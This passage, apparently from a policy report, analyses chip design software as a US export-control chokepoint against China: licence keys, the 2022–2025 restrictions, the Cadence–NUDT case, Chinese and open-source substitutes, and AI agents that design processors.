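Until the early 2000s, many customers bought permanent licences. They paid 15 to 20 percent of the price each year for updates, and in bad years some stopped paying and kept using the old version. Between about 2005 and 2015, Synopsys and Cadence moved most of their customers to fixed-term licences, so a customer that stops paying now loses the software. The suppliers made this change to get steadier income, but it also made their products much easier to withdraw.

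Suppliers usually control access with a key, a small signed file that lists the programs a customer may run, the number of simultaneous users and an expiry date. The customer installs the key on its own server, and each program checks it there when it starts. The supplier can end access by not sending the next key, which requires no connection to the customer's computers. Without such a connection, it usually can't stop the software before the current key expires, even if the contract or the law has already ended the customer's right to use it.

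How long a customer can keep using the software after a ban therefore depends on when its license key expires. Suppose a company receives a new key every January and a government forbids further deliveries in May. The company can use the software for eight more months. That is enough time to finish a chip that was five months from tape-out, but not one that it has just begun, since an advanced design takes at least a year. If its key had been due for renewal in June, it might have been unable to finish either chip.

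BIS clarified in the Federal Register (2024) that a software key needs an export licence whenever the software it unlocks does. This applies even if a company on the Entity List already has the software and only needs a new key. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Export Controls on Software License Keys* adds that a renewal may need an export licence even if the first key did not, for instance because the customer has since been added to the Entity List.

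Updates and technical support can stop sooner than the software itself. According to Randall, when new US restrictions briefly covered all of China in mid-2025, Chinese customers could still run the programs they had licensed but had only limited access to the suppliers' support websites. A team close to tape-out may depend on that support, because a program can crash on an unusually large design or report errors that aren't there. The foundry also keeps revising its rule files, and an old version of the software may not be able to read the new ones.

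Cloud access is the easiest to end, because the software runs on computers that the supplier or its partner controls. Cadence's *FY 2025 Form 10-K* describes one such service, OnCloud. The supplier can close an account within minutes and can see how much each customer uses. Even when customers run the software themselves, many pay according to how much they use, which gives suppliers detailed records of the programs each customer runs. These records could help a government detect an unusual customer, such as a company that claims to make household electronics but runs timing analysis on a very large chip.

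A company that is cut off keeps its own work, including its netlists, finished layouts and RTL code, which is ordinary text that other companies' software can read. It also keeps its emulators, which are physical machines, although they need keys and maintenance too. The cut-off is also easy to reverse. When the US government lifted its restrictions in July 2025, Synopsys (2025) began restoring its Chinese customers' access and had no machines to ship or reinstall.

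### Substitutes, copies and old versions

How easily a company can replace its design software depends on the step. It could change simulators in a few months, because the code and most tests follow open standards. Replacing the synthesis program is harder, but a weaker one still produces a correct circuit, though a somewhat larger or slower one. The sign-off programs are the hardest to replace, because the foundry decides which ones it accepts. A government that wanted to stop advanced designs with the fewest restrictions would therefore start with sign-off. But the foundry can undo such a restriction by accepting another program or running the checks for its customers.

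The software's main weakness as a chokepoint is that it can be copied. A company that has the installation files can install the program on any number of computers, and a copy with the license key check removed runs without the supplier's permission. Unlike stolen drawings of a lithography machine, a stolen program can be used as is. But it only works for the manufacturing processes and rule files that existed when it was stolen, so the thief has to steal a newer version for the next generation of processes.

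The useful life of an old version therefore depends on how fast the customer's foundry advances. TSMC introduces a new process every two or three years, and a designer that wants to use it needs recent software that TSMC has certified. A Chinese designer that has to use SMIC's 7-nanometre process needs new versions much less. SMIC can keep writing its rule files in the format that the old software reads, and engineers can learn to work around the software's known bugs. Five-year-old software may be adequate for SMIC's customers even if it is useless to TSMC's, so keeping Chinese companies away from leading-edge foundries also makes it easier for them to manage without new design software.

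## What happened when the United States restricted design software?

On 23 May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Cadence that it needed a licence to supply chip design software to anyone in China. BIS withdrew the requirement forty days later, on 2 July. This was the closest the United States has come to cutting the whole Chinese chip industry off from electronic design automation (EDA) software. Its other restrictions apply to particular organisations, transistors or factories.

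| Date | Legal instrument | What needs a licence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Entity List | Any item under US export rules, including EDA, for China's National University of Defense Technology | In force |
| May 2019 | Entity List | The same for Huawei | In force |
| August 2022 | General rule (ECCN 3D006) | Software specially designed for chips with gate-all-around transistors | In force |
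| December 2024 | General rule on end uses | Any EDA software under US export rules for designing advanced chips that will be made in China | In force |
| May 2025 | "Is informed" letters | Ordinary EDA software and related technology for anyone in China | Withdrawn in July 2025 |
| October 2025 | Presidential announcement | "Critical software", never defined | Never took effect |

### Huawei went on designing

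After Huawei's listing in May 2019, Synopsys told its employees to suspend software updates for the company and put new sales of circuit blocks on hold, according to a Nikkei report summarised in CDRinfo's *Huawei Loses Access to Chip Design Updates from Synopsys*. Only Cadence could have replaced Synopsys for advanced chips, and it had to obey the same law.

A year later, the U.S. Department of Commerce complained in *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List* that Huawei was undermining the listing by continuing to design chips with American software and have foreign foundries make them. The listing restricted new deliveries, but Huawei could keep running the programs it had already installed until their licence keys expired. In October 2020, seventeen months after the listing, Huawei launched the Kirin 9000, a phone chip that TSMC made on its 5-nanometre process, then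 the most advanced in production.

In May 2020 the Commerce Department extended its rules to chips that foreign foundries make from Huawei's designs. That stopped Huawei from getting its best designs made, which losing software updates had not done. The software restriction might have hurt Huawei more over time, since each new TSMC process needs newer tools, but the foundry restriction took effect too soon to tell.

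### A control on one kind of transistor

The first general restriction on EDA software applied to a technology, the gate-all-around transistor, instead of a company. A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on an electrode, the gate, turns the current through a channel on or off. In older chips the gate lay flat on top of the channel. As channels got shorter, current began to leak through underneath even when the switch was off, so chipmakers turned the channel into an upright fin with the gate on three sides. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the channel completely. The channel is usually a stack of thin sheets, each surrounded by the gate, which together carry more current than a single sheet.

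The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed in December 2021 to control software for designing such chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) put this into US law as a new classification, ECCN 3D006. The bureau expected these chips to have both military and commercial uses, for instance in satellites. The control took effect in October 2022 and applies to China and many other countries.

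3D006 covers a program that is "specially designed" for chips with these transistors and also specially designed either to turn a circuit description into a finished layout or to optimise power or timing. This applies whether or not the supplier delivers the program with a foundry's process design kit.

The suppliers' main objection was that they could not tell which programs the control covered. Under US rules, a specially designed item has features responsible for the controlled function, but several exceptions can release it. One exception releases a product that its maker developed for use with both controlled and uncontrolled items. For example, engineers use the same placement and routing program for chips with fins and chips with gate-all-around transistors, changing mostly the foundry's data and some of the models. If the exception applies, the supplier can export the program without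 a licence under 3D006, and the control covers very little. Otherwise, the control may cover the main product of every large supplier.

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens jointly asked BIS to settle this, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Semiconductor Companies Seek Clarity on New BIS ECAD Software Control* (2022). Synopsys also asked BIS to confirm that two of the exceptions could apply. STMicroelectronics, a European chipmaker, pointed out that the EU has no standard definition of "specially designed", so countries could interpret the same agreed control differently. An industry working group estimated that the three suppliers had 5,000 to 10,000 customers, many of whom might need licences. It also warned that pirated software retains all its essential capabilities and that its users may ignore export rules.

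These companies had a commercial interest in a narrow reading, but BIS itself wrote in the rule that it can be hard to tell whether a particular program meets the "specially designed" requirement, and it asked the industry which features help most with these transistors. The wording remained, and a June 2026 webinar by the ESD Alliance (2026), the EDA industry's association, still described 3D006 as covering "certain" software specially designed for such chips.

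The control also had little to do with AI chips when BIS introduced it, because the leading accelerators of the time used fin-shaped transistors. OpenAI's Jalapeño, from 2026, still uses them, because TSMC did not adopt gate-all-around transistors until its 2-nanometre process. AMD's MI455X accelerator uses that process, so 3D006 now covers a step in designing the most advanced AI chips.

### December 2024: the factory matters

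A Chinese company designing a 7-nanometre accelerator for SMIC did not need software for gate-all-around transistors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) addressed such designs more directly. The law firm Thompson Hine explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows a customer will use EDA software to design an advanced chip for production in China or certain other countries. The same applies to software that simulates how a transistor is made and behaves.

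The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows. US rules treat awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. But engineers can write and simulate a circuit before they choose a foundry, so the supplier may not learn that the chip is for SMIC until the customer asks for help with SMIC's rule files, late in the design. According to the ESD Alliance, a supplier that knows which Chinese factory will make the chip also needs a licence for much of its software, even if it doesn't know whether that factory makes advanced chips.

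BIS also created new classifications for more specialised programs. According to the ESD Alliance, these cover software for combining several chips in one package, for multipatterning, and for correcting the distortions of lithography. SMIC relies on multipatterning, which exposes a layer more than once, to make its 7-nanometre chips. If a layer needs parallel wires 40 nanometres apart but the machine can print them no closer than 80, the software assigns every other wire to a second mask, and the foundry exposes the layer twice. For more complicated shapes, the software must find a division in which no two neighbours on the same mask are too close, or report that none exists. Controlling this software further hinders a foundry that already lacks the best machines.

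On the same day, BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List, including Empyrean, the largest Chinese EDA company. So the US government was restricting both American design software in China and the best-known Chinese alternative.

Cloud software is a possible gap in all these rules. The lawyers at the ESD Alliance webinar advised that providing software as an online service is not in itself an export, but that the rules may apply if a customer downloads the program or uses it to create controlled technology. Thompson Hine thinks the 2024 clarification on licence keys may cover some online services. It would be odd for the law to cover cloud use least, because suppliers can monitor and end it more easily than any other kind of use.

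### Forty days in 2025

The May 2025 restriction came out of a trade dispute. In April, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and for magnets made from them. Manufacturers need these magnets for electric motors, aircraft and weapons. The two governments agreed on a truce in Geneva on 12 May, but US officials soon complained that China was approving magnet exports too slowly.

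BIS then wrote to the three large EDA suppliers. Cadence described the terms in a stock exchange filing, reproduced in TipRanks' *Cadence Design says engaging with BIS for clarification on EDA export license*. Cadence needed a licence for software under ECCN 3D991 and technology under 3E991 whenever a party to the transaction was in China or was a Chinese military user, wherever located. BIS cited an "unacceptable risk" that these products would end up in military use.

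Until then, suppliers could usually export products in these two classes, ordinary design software and many licensed circuit blocks, to unlisted Chinese companies without an export licence. The new restriction applied equally to companies that designed chips for washing machines and those that designed AI accelerators.

BIS had usually sent "is informed" letters to restrict sales of a product to named companies. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* describes a new use of the letters, which treated China itself as the risk. BIS had sent a similar letter about NVIDIA's H20 chip that April. BIS can issue such letters quickly, but companies that don't receive one have to guess at the rules. Three suppliers held most of the market, so it hardly mattered that the letters bound only their recipients.

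The suppliers cut off Chinese customers at different times. The US government notified Cadence and Siemens on 23 May. Synopsys told investors on 28 May that it had received no notice and confirmed its forecast for the year, according to Finviz's *Synopsys (SNPS) Halts Guidance After BIS China Export Notice*. It received its letter on 29 May. Caixin Global's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025) reports that on the same day, a source at a Chinese chip company could no longer download Cadence's software or Siemens' Calibre but could still access Synopsys's software.

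On 30 May Synopsys told its staff in China that it was blocking sales and deliveries there and taking no new orders. According to RTHK's *Chip design firm Synopsys forced to stop Chinese sales* (2025), the block also covered employees of international customers working at sites in China, so an American chip company could not renew software for its engineers in Shanghai. Kirkland & Ellis advised that suppliers could not provide updates, patches or other services for programs already installed in China.

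The three companies had about 80 percent of the Chinese market, according to a Financial Times report cited in TechNode's *US reportedly orders top EDA firms to halt services to China* (2025). Schnitger Corporation's *US government tells vendors to stop selling EDA in China* (2025) quotes a Reuters figure of more than 70 percent. China provided 16 percent of Synopsys's revenue in its 2024 financial year and 12 percent of Cadence's in 2024. Finviz put China's share of Synopsys's revenue at roughly 12 percent by May 2025.

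Synopsys suspended its forecast, and its shares fell more than 10 percent in two days, as Bloomberg Law's *Synopsys Suspends Guidance After US Notice on Export Curbs* (2025) reports. Cadence kept its forecast. Investors expected Chinese design software suppliers to gain, and Yicai Global's *Chinese Chip Design Software Stocks Jump as Synopsys, Cadence Weigh Impact* describes a jump in those companies' shares.

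Washington restricted several exports that month, including design software, aircraft engine parts and ethane, a raw material for plastics. After talks in London in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that as China approved rare earth exports, the US would lift measures it had imposed when rare earths were not arriving. On 2 July Synopsys (2025) announced that BIS had rescinded its letter, effective immediately. Cadence received the same news that day and began restoring its customers' access.

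This sequence fits poorly with the reason BIS gave in the letters, because the risk that a Chinese company would pass software to the military is unlikely to have disappeared in forty days. The US government may still have believed the risk was real and decided that magnets mattered more. But a company or foreign government that reads such a letter in future has reason to ask what Washington wants in exchange for withdrawing it.

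### What so short a cut-off can show

The episode is good evidence that the United States has legal control over design software. Three companies, one of them German-owned, stopped serving China within about a week because of unpublished letters from BIS, and they began to restore service as soon as BIS allowed it.

The forty-day cut-off is poor evidence of how well Chinese companies could manage without the software, because most of them never lost it. If every customer had a license key that lasted one year, and renewal dates were spread evenly, only 11 percent of customers (40 ÷ 365) would have needed a new key during the cut-off. Had it continued, about half would have lost access after six months and all of them after a year. If keys lasted three years, under 4 percent would have lost access after forty days.

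Forty days is also at most about a tenth of the time it takes to design an advanced chip. A team that needed a patch could wait or work on something else. Few managers would retrain their engineers and move a half-finished design to a Chinese program because of a restriction that might end the next month, so the cut-off didn't test the substitutes either.

Some effects lasted longer. In September 2025 Synopsys's chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, told investors that the export restrictions had disrupted new design projects in China and hurt sales of licensed circuit blocks. Synopsys's shares fell by about 36 percent in a day. Ghazi also blamed problems at a large foundry customer and some of the company's own decisions, so we can't tell how much of the fall the restrictions caused. His account is still plausible, because customers who choose circuit blocks for a new chip commit themselves for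 years, and in June 2025 Chinese customers had no reason to expect that Synopsys could deliver.

Chinese companies now had to plan for another cut-off. In June 2025 GigaDevice, a Chinese chip designer, warned investors that reduced access to key software could weaken its design work. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, argued after the reversal that the lack of detail in May had signaled a tactical move. But a Chinese manager in May could not know whether the restriction would last six weeks or ten years, so the sensible precaution was to download every available update and ask for longer-lasting license keys. The short cut-off may therefore have made a later one less effective. Fear of equipment controls had similarly led Chinese chipmakers to stockpile machines.

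### Cadence and the military university

On 28 July 2025, less than four weeks after the letters ended, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. Its customer was the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which answers to China's Central Military Commission. BIS had put NUDT on the Entity List in February 2015 because it used American processors in the TianHe supercomputers, which US officials believed were used to simulate nuclear explosions.

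Cadence's Chinese subsidiary continued to supply NUDT under an alias for the university, Central South CAD Center. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* lists 56 transactions worth $45.3 million between 2015 and 2020.

| What Cadence supplied | Transactions | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, sold | 10 | $22.0 million |
| Hardware and related software, lent | 22 | $9.9 million |
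| Licensed circuit blocks | 7 | $10.8 million |
| Software, sold | 17 | $2.6 million |

Hardware, presumably machines for testing chip designs before manufacture, accounts for about 70 percent of the value, and software for only 6 percent. Controls on EDA therefore have to cover hardware as well as software. The hardware is also easier to trace because someone has to deliver and install it.

Cadence had plenty of information about its customer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, Cadence's export control officer told colleagues about NUDT's listing the day it happened. Cadence employees later installed equipment on the NUDT campus. In May 2015 the head of sales in China asked colleagues to write the university's name only in Chinese characters and to use the cover name in English, because the subject was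 too sensitive. The customer database listed the address as 54 Beiya Road, which doesn't exist, although there is a 54 Deya Road on the NUDT campus.

Cadence's lawyers in the United States noticed the connection only in 2020, when a change in the rules on military customers led them to check more carefully. Cadence ended the relationship but then let the customer transfer its contracts to Phytium, a processor company that shared staff with NUDT. It kept supplying Phytium with software and circuit blocks until February 2021. BIS put Phytium on the Entity List that April.

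The Cadence case shows that a supplier's records do little to help detect forbidden users if the employees who know the customer earn commissions on sales to it. At Cadence, some of these employees hid the facts from the compliance staff. A government that relies on suppliers to detect forbidden users has to make it expensive for them not to know who their customers are. Cadence agreed to pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties, about three times the value of the sales but less than 3 percent of its 2025 revenue. The Justice Department gave it only partial credit for cooperating, partly because it had not offered interviews with certain employees in China.

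According to the order, gaps in Cadence's systems also let three companies on the Entity List, including Huawei and SMIC, download its software between 2016 and 2021. They received no keys for most of these downloads, so the key requirement still largely kept them from using the software.

The Commerce Department was also investigating whether Synopsys had supplied Huawei's chip unit and SMIC through affiliates in China, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys Probed for Allegedly Supplying Chip Design Software to Chinese Companies*. The investigation does not establish that Synopsys did so, and the report did not identify the tools involved.

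### From "critical software" to December 2026

The truce over rare earths broke down in the autumn of 2025. At the end of September BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed organisations. EDA suppliers therefore had to check who owned each of their thousands of customers. On 9 October China announced much wider controls on rare earths, including on foreign products that contain small amounts of Chinese material. It planned to decide case by case whether to allow exports for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below.

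Trump replied the next day that the United States would restrict exports of "any and all critical software" to China from 1 November and add a 100 percent tariff. He didn't define the term, which could have covered EDA, operating systems, aircraft design programs or business software. Washington had restricted EDA exports and then lifted the restrictions a few months earlier, so chip companies had good reason to think EDA was included.

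The controls never came into force. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended its October rules for a year, and the United States did the same with its ownership rule. For the second time in six months, each government had used the threat of supply restrictions to get the other to withdraw its own.

In 2026 the US government tightened other controls but did not repeat the general ban on EDA. The ESD Alliance's June overview lists the 2022 and 2024 measures as the main rules on design software. It also reports closer scrutiny of licence applications and more emphasis on enforcement.

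The November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips did not change this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists no new restriction on design software among the rule's main changes. BIS thus acted on a Chinese company's rented access to AI chips but left rented access to design software under the older, less certain rules. Later that month, White House adviser Kevin Hassett said that Washington would tighten controls on high-end semiconductors if it confirmed that some of the most advanced ones had reached China, but he was referring to chips rather than design software (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

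### What the restrictions cost the United States

Synopsys and Cadence together earned about $1.5 billion in China in 2024, and both spend roughly a third of their revenue on research and development. If they reduced that spending in proportion to lost revenue, a permanent ban would cut it by about $500 million a year. They might instead protect research and accept lower profits. But a program costs nearly the same to write however many customers buy it, so losing a customer hurts a software company's profits more than it would hurt the profits of a manufacturer, which would save on materials.

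The actual cut-off cost far less. It lasted 34 days for Synopsys and 40 days for Cadence, and at the 2024 rate the two companies would have earned about $150 million in China in that time. They probably recovered much of that afterwards, since their customers still needed the software. Ghazi had already said in May 2025 that growth in China was slowing, partly because of the cumulative effect of earlier restrictions, so the letters did not cause all of the later decline.

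A ban that lasts long enough to deny China EDA software also pays for a replacement if Chinese companies spend what they would have spent on it on domestic alternatives. Chinese suppliers then gain both revenue and users who report faults. SMIC benefited in this way when Huawei could no longer order from TSMC.

Licensing delays even the sales that BIS eventually approves. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of applications were waiting at BIS, and quoted an official who called the backlog the longest in more than thirty years. A chip designer that waits several months for a software key may miss its date at the foundry. SEMI, the ESD Alliance's parent association, asked Congress in March 2026 for more transparency in licensing. SEMI also reports that the government now seldom consults the technical committees through which industry used to comment on draft rules. EDA companies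 want fewer restrictions, but they are also the ones who can tell officials whether a phrase like "specially designed" matches any real product.

Customers' doubts about supply are harder to quantify. The May 2025 letters affected international companies' design offices in China as well as Chinese companies. An international company can move the design work out of China, which would serve US policy, or keep Chinese design software as a backup, which would not. Customers in other countries have also seen the United States restrict a standard commercial product during a tariff dispute. The alternatives are weaker for now, but these customers have a reason to welcome a better one.

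Despite these costs, the restrictions benefit security if they keep software from organisations like NUDT. A targeted listing can achieve most of that benefit at little commercial cost, provided that suppliers enforce it. The general cut-off of 2025 cost more and ended before it could deny anyone much software, so its main benefit was whatever it contributed to the deal on rare earths.

### China's countermeasures

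China's rare-earth controls worked faster than the American software controls. A car factory may hold only a few weeks' supply of magnets, and in May 2025 Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week because it lacked them. A Chinese chip designer with valid license keys could work for months without a delivery. In the simple model of delay, the two cases differ in useful stock. Design software and large supplies of rare-earth magnets both take years to replace, and the side whose stock runs out first is under more pressure to settle. Washington might have had the advantage after a year, when most keys would have expired, but it could not wait that long.

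Beijing could also delay Synopsys's purchase of Ansys, an engineering software company. Both companies were American, but they sold enough in China to need approval from its competition regulator. The deal had been pending since January 2024, and the main Western authorities had cleared it by the end of May 2025. The Financial Times reported in June that the Chinese regulator had postponed its approval after the US restrictions. The regulator approved the merger on 14 July, twelve days after BIS withdrew the letters, and Synopsys completed the purchase three days later.

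The timing suggests a connection but does not prove one, because the regulator also had competition questions to consider. Its conditions included a requirement that the merged company keep honouring existing contracts with Chinese customers. If BIS sends another letter, Synopsys will have to obey it and may then breach that requirement. The Chinese authorities could respond with a fine or other penalties, so a future cut-off could cost the company more than its lost sales. Merger review gives China leverage only while a company has a deal to approve, but large EDA suppliers have grown by acquisition and will probably need Chinese consent again.

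China has also begun to extend its export controls to technology. Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies* reports that the commerce ministry will add 40 products from the AI, biotechnology and solar industries to a list for which exporters must register beforehand. If the AI entries cover chip design, a Chinese company might have to register before sending design files abroad, for instance to a foundry or engineering partner. Registration is weaker than a licence requirement, but it would show the ministry which foreign companies depend on Chinese design work. Officials would need to know that before they could restrict that work.

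## Can China, open-source projects or AI replace the leading design software?

Huawei presented a new 7-nanometre phone chip in 2023, four years after the US government first restricted its access to American design software. Nobody outside the company has established which programs its engineers used. They may have kept the American programs or obtained them indirectly, bought Chinese ones, or used free ones, and any designer that loses its suppliers has the same options. Since late 2025, designers have also been able to use AI systems to do some of the design work and help write the missing software.

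### How Huawei may have kept designing

Richardson and Aarne's *Holes In the Chip Design Software Export Controls* considers three explanations: piracy, contracts that outlasted the restrictions, and purchases through front companies.

They think piracy is the least likely option. It is technically possible, and they point to a chip company that bypassed Synopsys's licence keys. But Chinese writers they cite consider a cracked program hardly worth using, because the foundry keeps changing its process design kit (PDK), by the authors' estimate about once a month. A foundry that supports only the latest kit would notice a customer using outdated software. Huawei also sells its products in many countries where a software company could sue it.

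The argument about foundries is convincing for TSMC but less so for SMIC, which made Huawei's chip. SMIC is under US restrictions and depends on Huawei's orders, so it has little reason to refuse a chip because of the software used to design it.

The second explanation is that Huawei used software it had licensed rather than pirated. Sources disagree on whether Huawei's software contracts usually lasted one year or three. If Huawei installed three-year keys just before its listing in May 2019, they would have worked until May 2022. A chip in a phone that went on sale in late August 2023 probably had to be finished by late 2022, so such keys would have covered most of the work. Richardson and Aarne also heard a rumour that Huawei signed a multi-year contract just before the controls of 2022. This is harder to believe because American suppliers had needed an export licence to deliver to Huawei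 since 2019.

Richardson and Aarne favour the third explanation. Someone can set up a front company within days, while BIS, which has little money for monitoring, may need years to shut it down. Their evidence mostly shows that Huawei had the opportunity to design the chip this way, rather than that it did so. Cadence's sales to the Chinese military university show that a restricted customer can buy under another name for years, at least if some of the supplier's employees help.

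Huawei offered its own explanation in March 2023, when it said that it and its partners had developed design tools for chips at 14 nanometres and above. Those tools came too late for most of the work on the 2023 chip, and Huawei did not claim that they could handle a 7-nanometre design like that one. But engineers can use new software for one design step and older American software for the next, so several of these explanations may be true.

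Richardson and Aarne also question whether restrictions on design software have ever worked on their own. When they wrote, every software restriction had come with a hardware restriction, and they think experts credited the software controls with damage that the hardware controls had done. Huawei's history supports their view, since the company kept designing chips until it lost access to TSMC.

### What Chinese suppliers can do

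A company that wants to stay within the law and keep its software up to date needs a Chinese supplier. Writing in TechNode in July 2025, Randall counted at least 60 Chinese design software companies, more than in the rest of the world combined, and they offer products for nearly every step of chip design. But the products that had passed customers' trials were mostly for analogue circuits or older manufacturing processes.

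| Supplier | Main design stages | Process coverage | Revenue in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empyrean | Analogue circuits, display panels, circuit simulation, some digital steps | Simulation down to 5 nm, most other analogue tools 28 nm | 1.2 billion yuan |
| Primarius | Transistor models, circuit simulation | 7 and 5 nm for parts of the process | 0.4 billion yuan |
| X-Epic | Simulation, formal verification, emulation of digital designs | Largely independent of the process | Not published |
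| Huawei and partners | Tools for Huawei's own use, circuit board design | 14 nm and above, as announced in 2023 | Not published |

A supplier may advertise a node that only some of its tools support. When Empyrean went public in 2022, its circuit simulator supported 5-nanometre processes, but its other analogue tools supported only 28-nanometre ones. Richardson and Aarne credit Empyrean with a complete set of tools at 28 nanometres, which Cadence had offered for thirteen years. Designing the large digital circuits of an AI accelerator also requires tools for synthesis, placement and routing, and timing analysis that support the same process. Randall says Empyrean and Primarius cover only part of what a 7- or 5-nanometre design requires.

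X-Epic has an easier task because simulation and formal verification work on the written description of a circuit, before anyone has chosen a foundry, so it can compete without a foundry's confidential data. It still has to persuade customers that its simulator finds the same errors as the one they trust, which they can check by running both on an old design.

The large number of Chinese suppliers is partly a weakness. Sixty companies split the available engineers and customers, and a designer who buys ten programs from ten companies has to make the programs work together. Synopsys and Cadence solved this problem by buying other companies. Empyrean tried to buy Xpeedic, a Chinese specialist in simulating chip packages, in 2025 but called off the purchase that July.

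Randall reports that Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens made more than 90 percent of design software sales in China in 2019 and about 80 percent in 2025. Their global share was around 70 percent, so Chinese companies still relied on them more than the rest of the world did. If the three companies kept losing ten percentage points every six years, they would hold more than half of the Chinese market until about 2043. A permanent ban would change that trend by forcing customers to switch.

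Empyrean's revenue of 1.2 billion yuan (about $170 million) is also far below the roughly $1.5 billion that Synopsys and Cadence together earned in China in the same year. Synopsys spends roughly fifteen times Empyrean's revenue on research and development. In the first half of 2025, which included most of the American cut-off, Empyrean's revenue grew by only 13 percent. Customers had little time to switch during those forty days, and companies usually pay for a new program long after they start testing it, so the cut-off could still have had a stronger effect later.

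In October 2025 Qiyunfang, a subsidiary of SiCarrier, an equipment maker with close ties to Huawei, presented software for drawing circuit diagrams and designing circuit boards. It replaces American products that Huawei also needs, but circuit boards only connect finished chips. Three months earlier, Randall wrote that even Huawei's Kirin and Ascend processors and the accelerators of Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip company, relied on imported chip design software. He works for a consultancy that helps Western technology companies sell in East Asia, so he has some interest in continued trade. If he is right, Huawei was still using American programs for its most important products two years after announcing its own.

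In October 2026 the leading suppliers still expected to do business in China. Synopsys was planning new products for Chinese customers, which suggests it did not expect Empyrean to take over the market soon.

### Free software and the missing foundry data

Nobody can cut a Chinese company off from OpenROAD, because anyone may download, use and change its code. Researchers led by the University of California, San Diego began the project in 2018 with money from DARPA, aiming to turn a circuit description into a layout within 24 hours without human help. OpenROAD covers placement, clock distribution and routing. Designers usually combine it with Yosys, a free program for logic synthesis.

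The project counts more than 600 tape-outs, at nodes from 180 down to 12 nanometres. Students, hobbyists and researchers designed most of these chips, largely for a 130-nanometre process at the American foundry SkyWater. Major chipmakers introduced 130-nanometre processes around 2001. Google paid for production runs on SkyWater's process that were free to designers. Efabless, which organised those runs, ran out of money and closed in March 2025, but other organisers have continued similar programmes. China has its own open-source project, iEDA, whose developers report test chips at 110 and 28 nanometres.

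OpenROAD lags so far behind partly because of its algorithms and partly because it lacks data on modern manufacturing processes. SkyWater, GlobalFoundries and the German institute IHP have published process design kits for 130 or 180 nanometres. TSMC, Samsung and SMIC keep their advanced kits secret, and a volunteer who has signed a confidentiality agreement can't put the contents into a public program. Researchers who want to try free software on a more modern process often use ASAP7, a teaching kit that imitates a 7-nanometre process. No factory runs that process, so nobody can manufacture the resulting designs.

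Kleinhans saw a dilemma for the United States and its allies. They can use their control over commercial design software to slow Chinese chip designers in the medium term, but that control depends on a small group of companies that also makes design expensive for everyone else. He recommended using this control while also supporting open-source alternatives. He thought free tools would make design more accessible at the older nodes that carmakers, factories and medical companies need, without reducing the large suppliers' dominance at the leading edge.

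This judgement was sound in 2022, and the tape-outs since then mostly support it. But it depends on the assumption that free tools improve slowly, because the volunteers and university groups who develop them have to find people who understand both the code and the physics. AI systems that can read and rewrite a large program weaken that assumption, and they can work on these tools because the code is public.

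### AI agents that design processors

An AI agent is a model that works towards a goal in many steps, running programs and reacting to the results. *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (December 2025) describes how agents designed two simple processors, with an engineer helping with debugging and synthesis. The agents divided each design into parts and wrote the code and the tests. Each processor took around a million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. One ran on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reprogram.

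That same month, the American start-up Verkor tried to design a processor without a human engineer. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes how the company gave its AI agent the RISC-V manuals, a few free programs and 219 words of requirements for a small RISC-V processor. The agent produced several complete layouts within twelve hours.

The agent began with a written proposal for a processor that works on five instructions at once, each at a different stage, like cars on an assembly line. It checked the proposal by tracing test cases through it one clock tick at a time, then wrote each part of the circuit together with a test. Next it ran whole programs on both the simulated processor and Spike, a program that imitates a correct RISC-V chip, and compared every value the two stored.

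In one test a value ended up in the wrong register. The agent converted the recording of the circuit's signals into a table, wrote a short script to find the first difference, and traced the fault to a jump command. When a program jumps, the processor must discard the command it has already fetched from the old location, but this processor carried it out. The agent corrected the fault and ran the test again.

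Once all the tests passed, it laid out the circuit with OpenROAD, read the timing report and revised the slow parts. It built complete versions with a one-cycle and a two-cycle delay after a jump, and found that the one-cycle version could still meet its timing target. The final processor runs at 1.48 gigahertz in simulation, a little short of the requested 1.6. It scores about the same on a benchmark as a slow Intel laptop chip from 2011.

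Verkor used the ASAP7 teaching kit, so this layout can't be manufactured. Excluding its memories, the processor would occupy less than 0.003 square millimetres. The requirements also had to be very exact. When Krishna and colleagues left out a limit on the average number of clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes designed a much slower processor. At one point it reasoned that fewer lines of code would make the circuit faster, which mistakes a hardware description for ordinary software. It learned of the error from the timing report.

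Five months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reported that a new version of the agent, using models released in April 2026, could handle tasks 80 times larger. The team asked it to design a circuit that speeds up language models using TurboQuant, a method Google had announced only that March. TurboQuant compresses the data that a model keeps about earlier parts of a text. The team knew of no existing hardware for it, so the agent could hardly have copied a design from its training data, as some critics suspected it had done for the RISC-V processor.

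In 80 hours the agent planned the circuit, wrote it, connected its simulation to real language-model software and laid it out for a large FPGA at 125 megahertz. The design contains 5,129 arithmetic units and would take up an estimated 5.7 square millimetres on TSMC's 16-nanometre process. During testing the agent found that its circuit for exponential functions was too inaccurate for some inputs, and replaced the formula with a more precise one.

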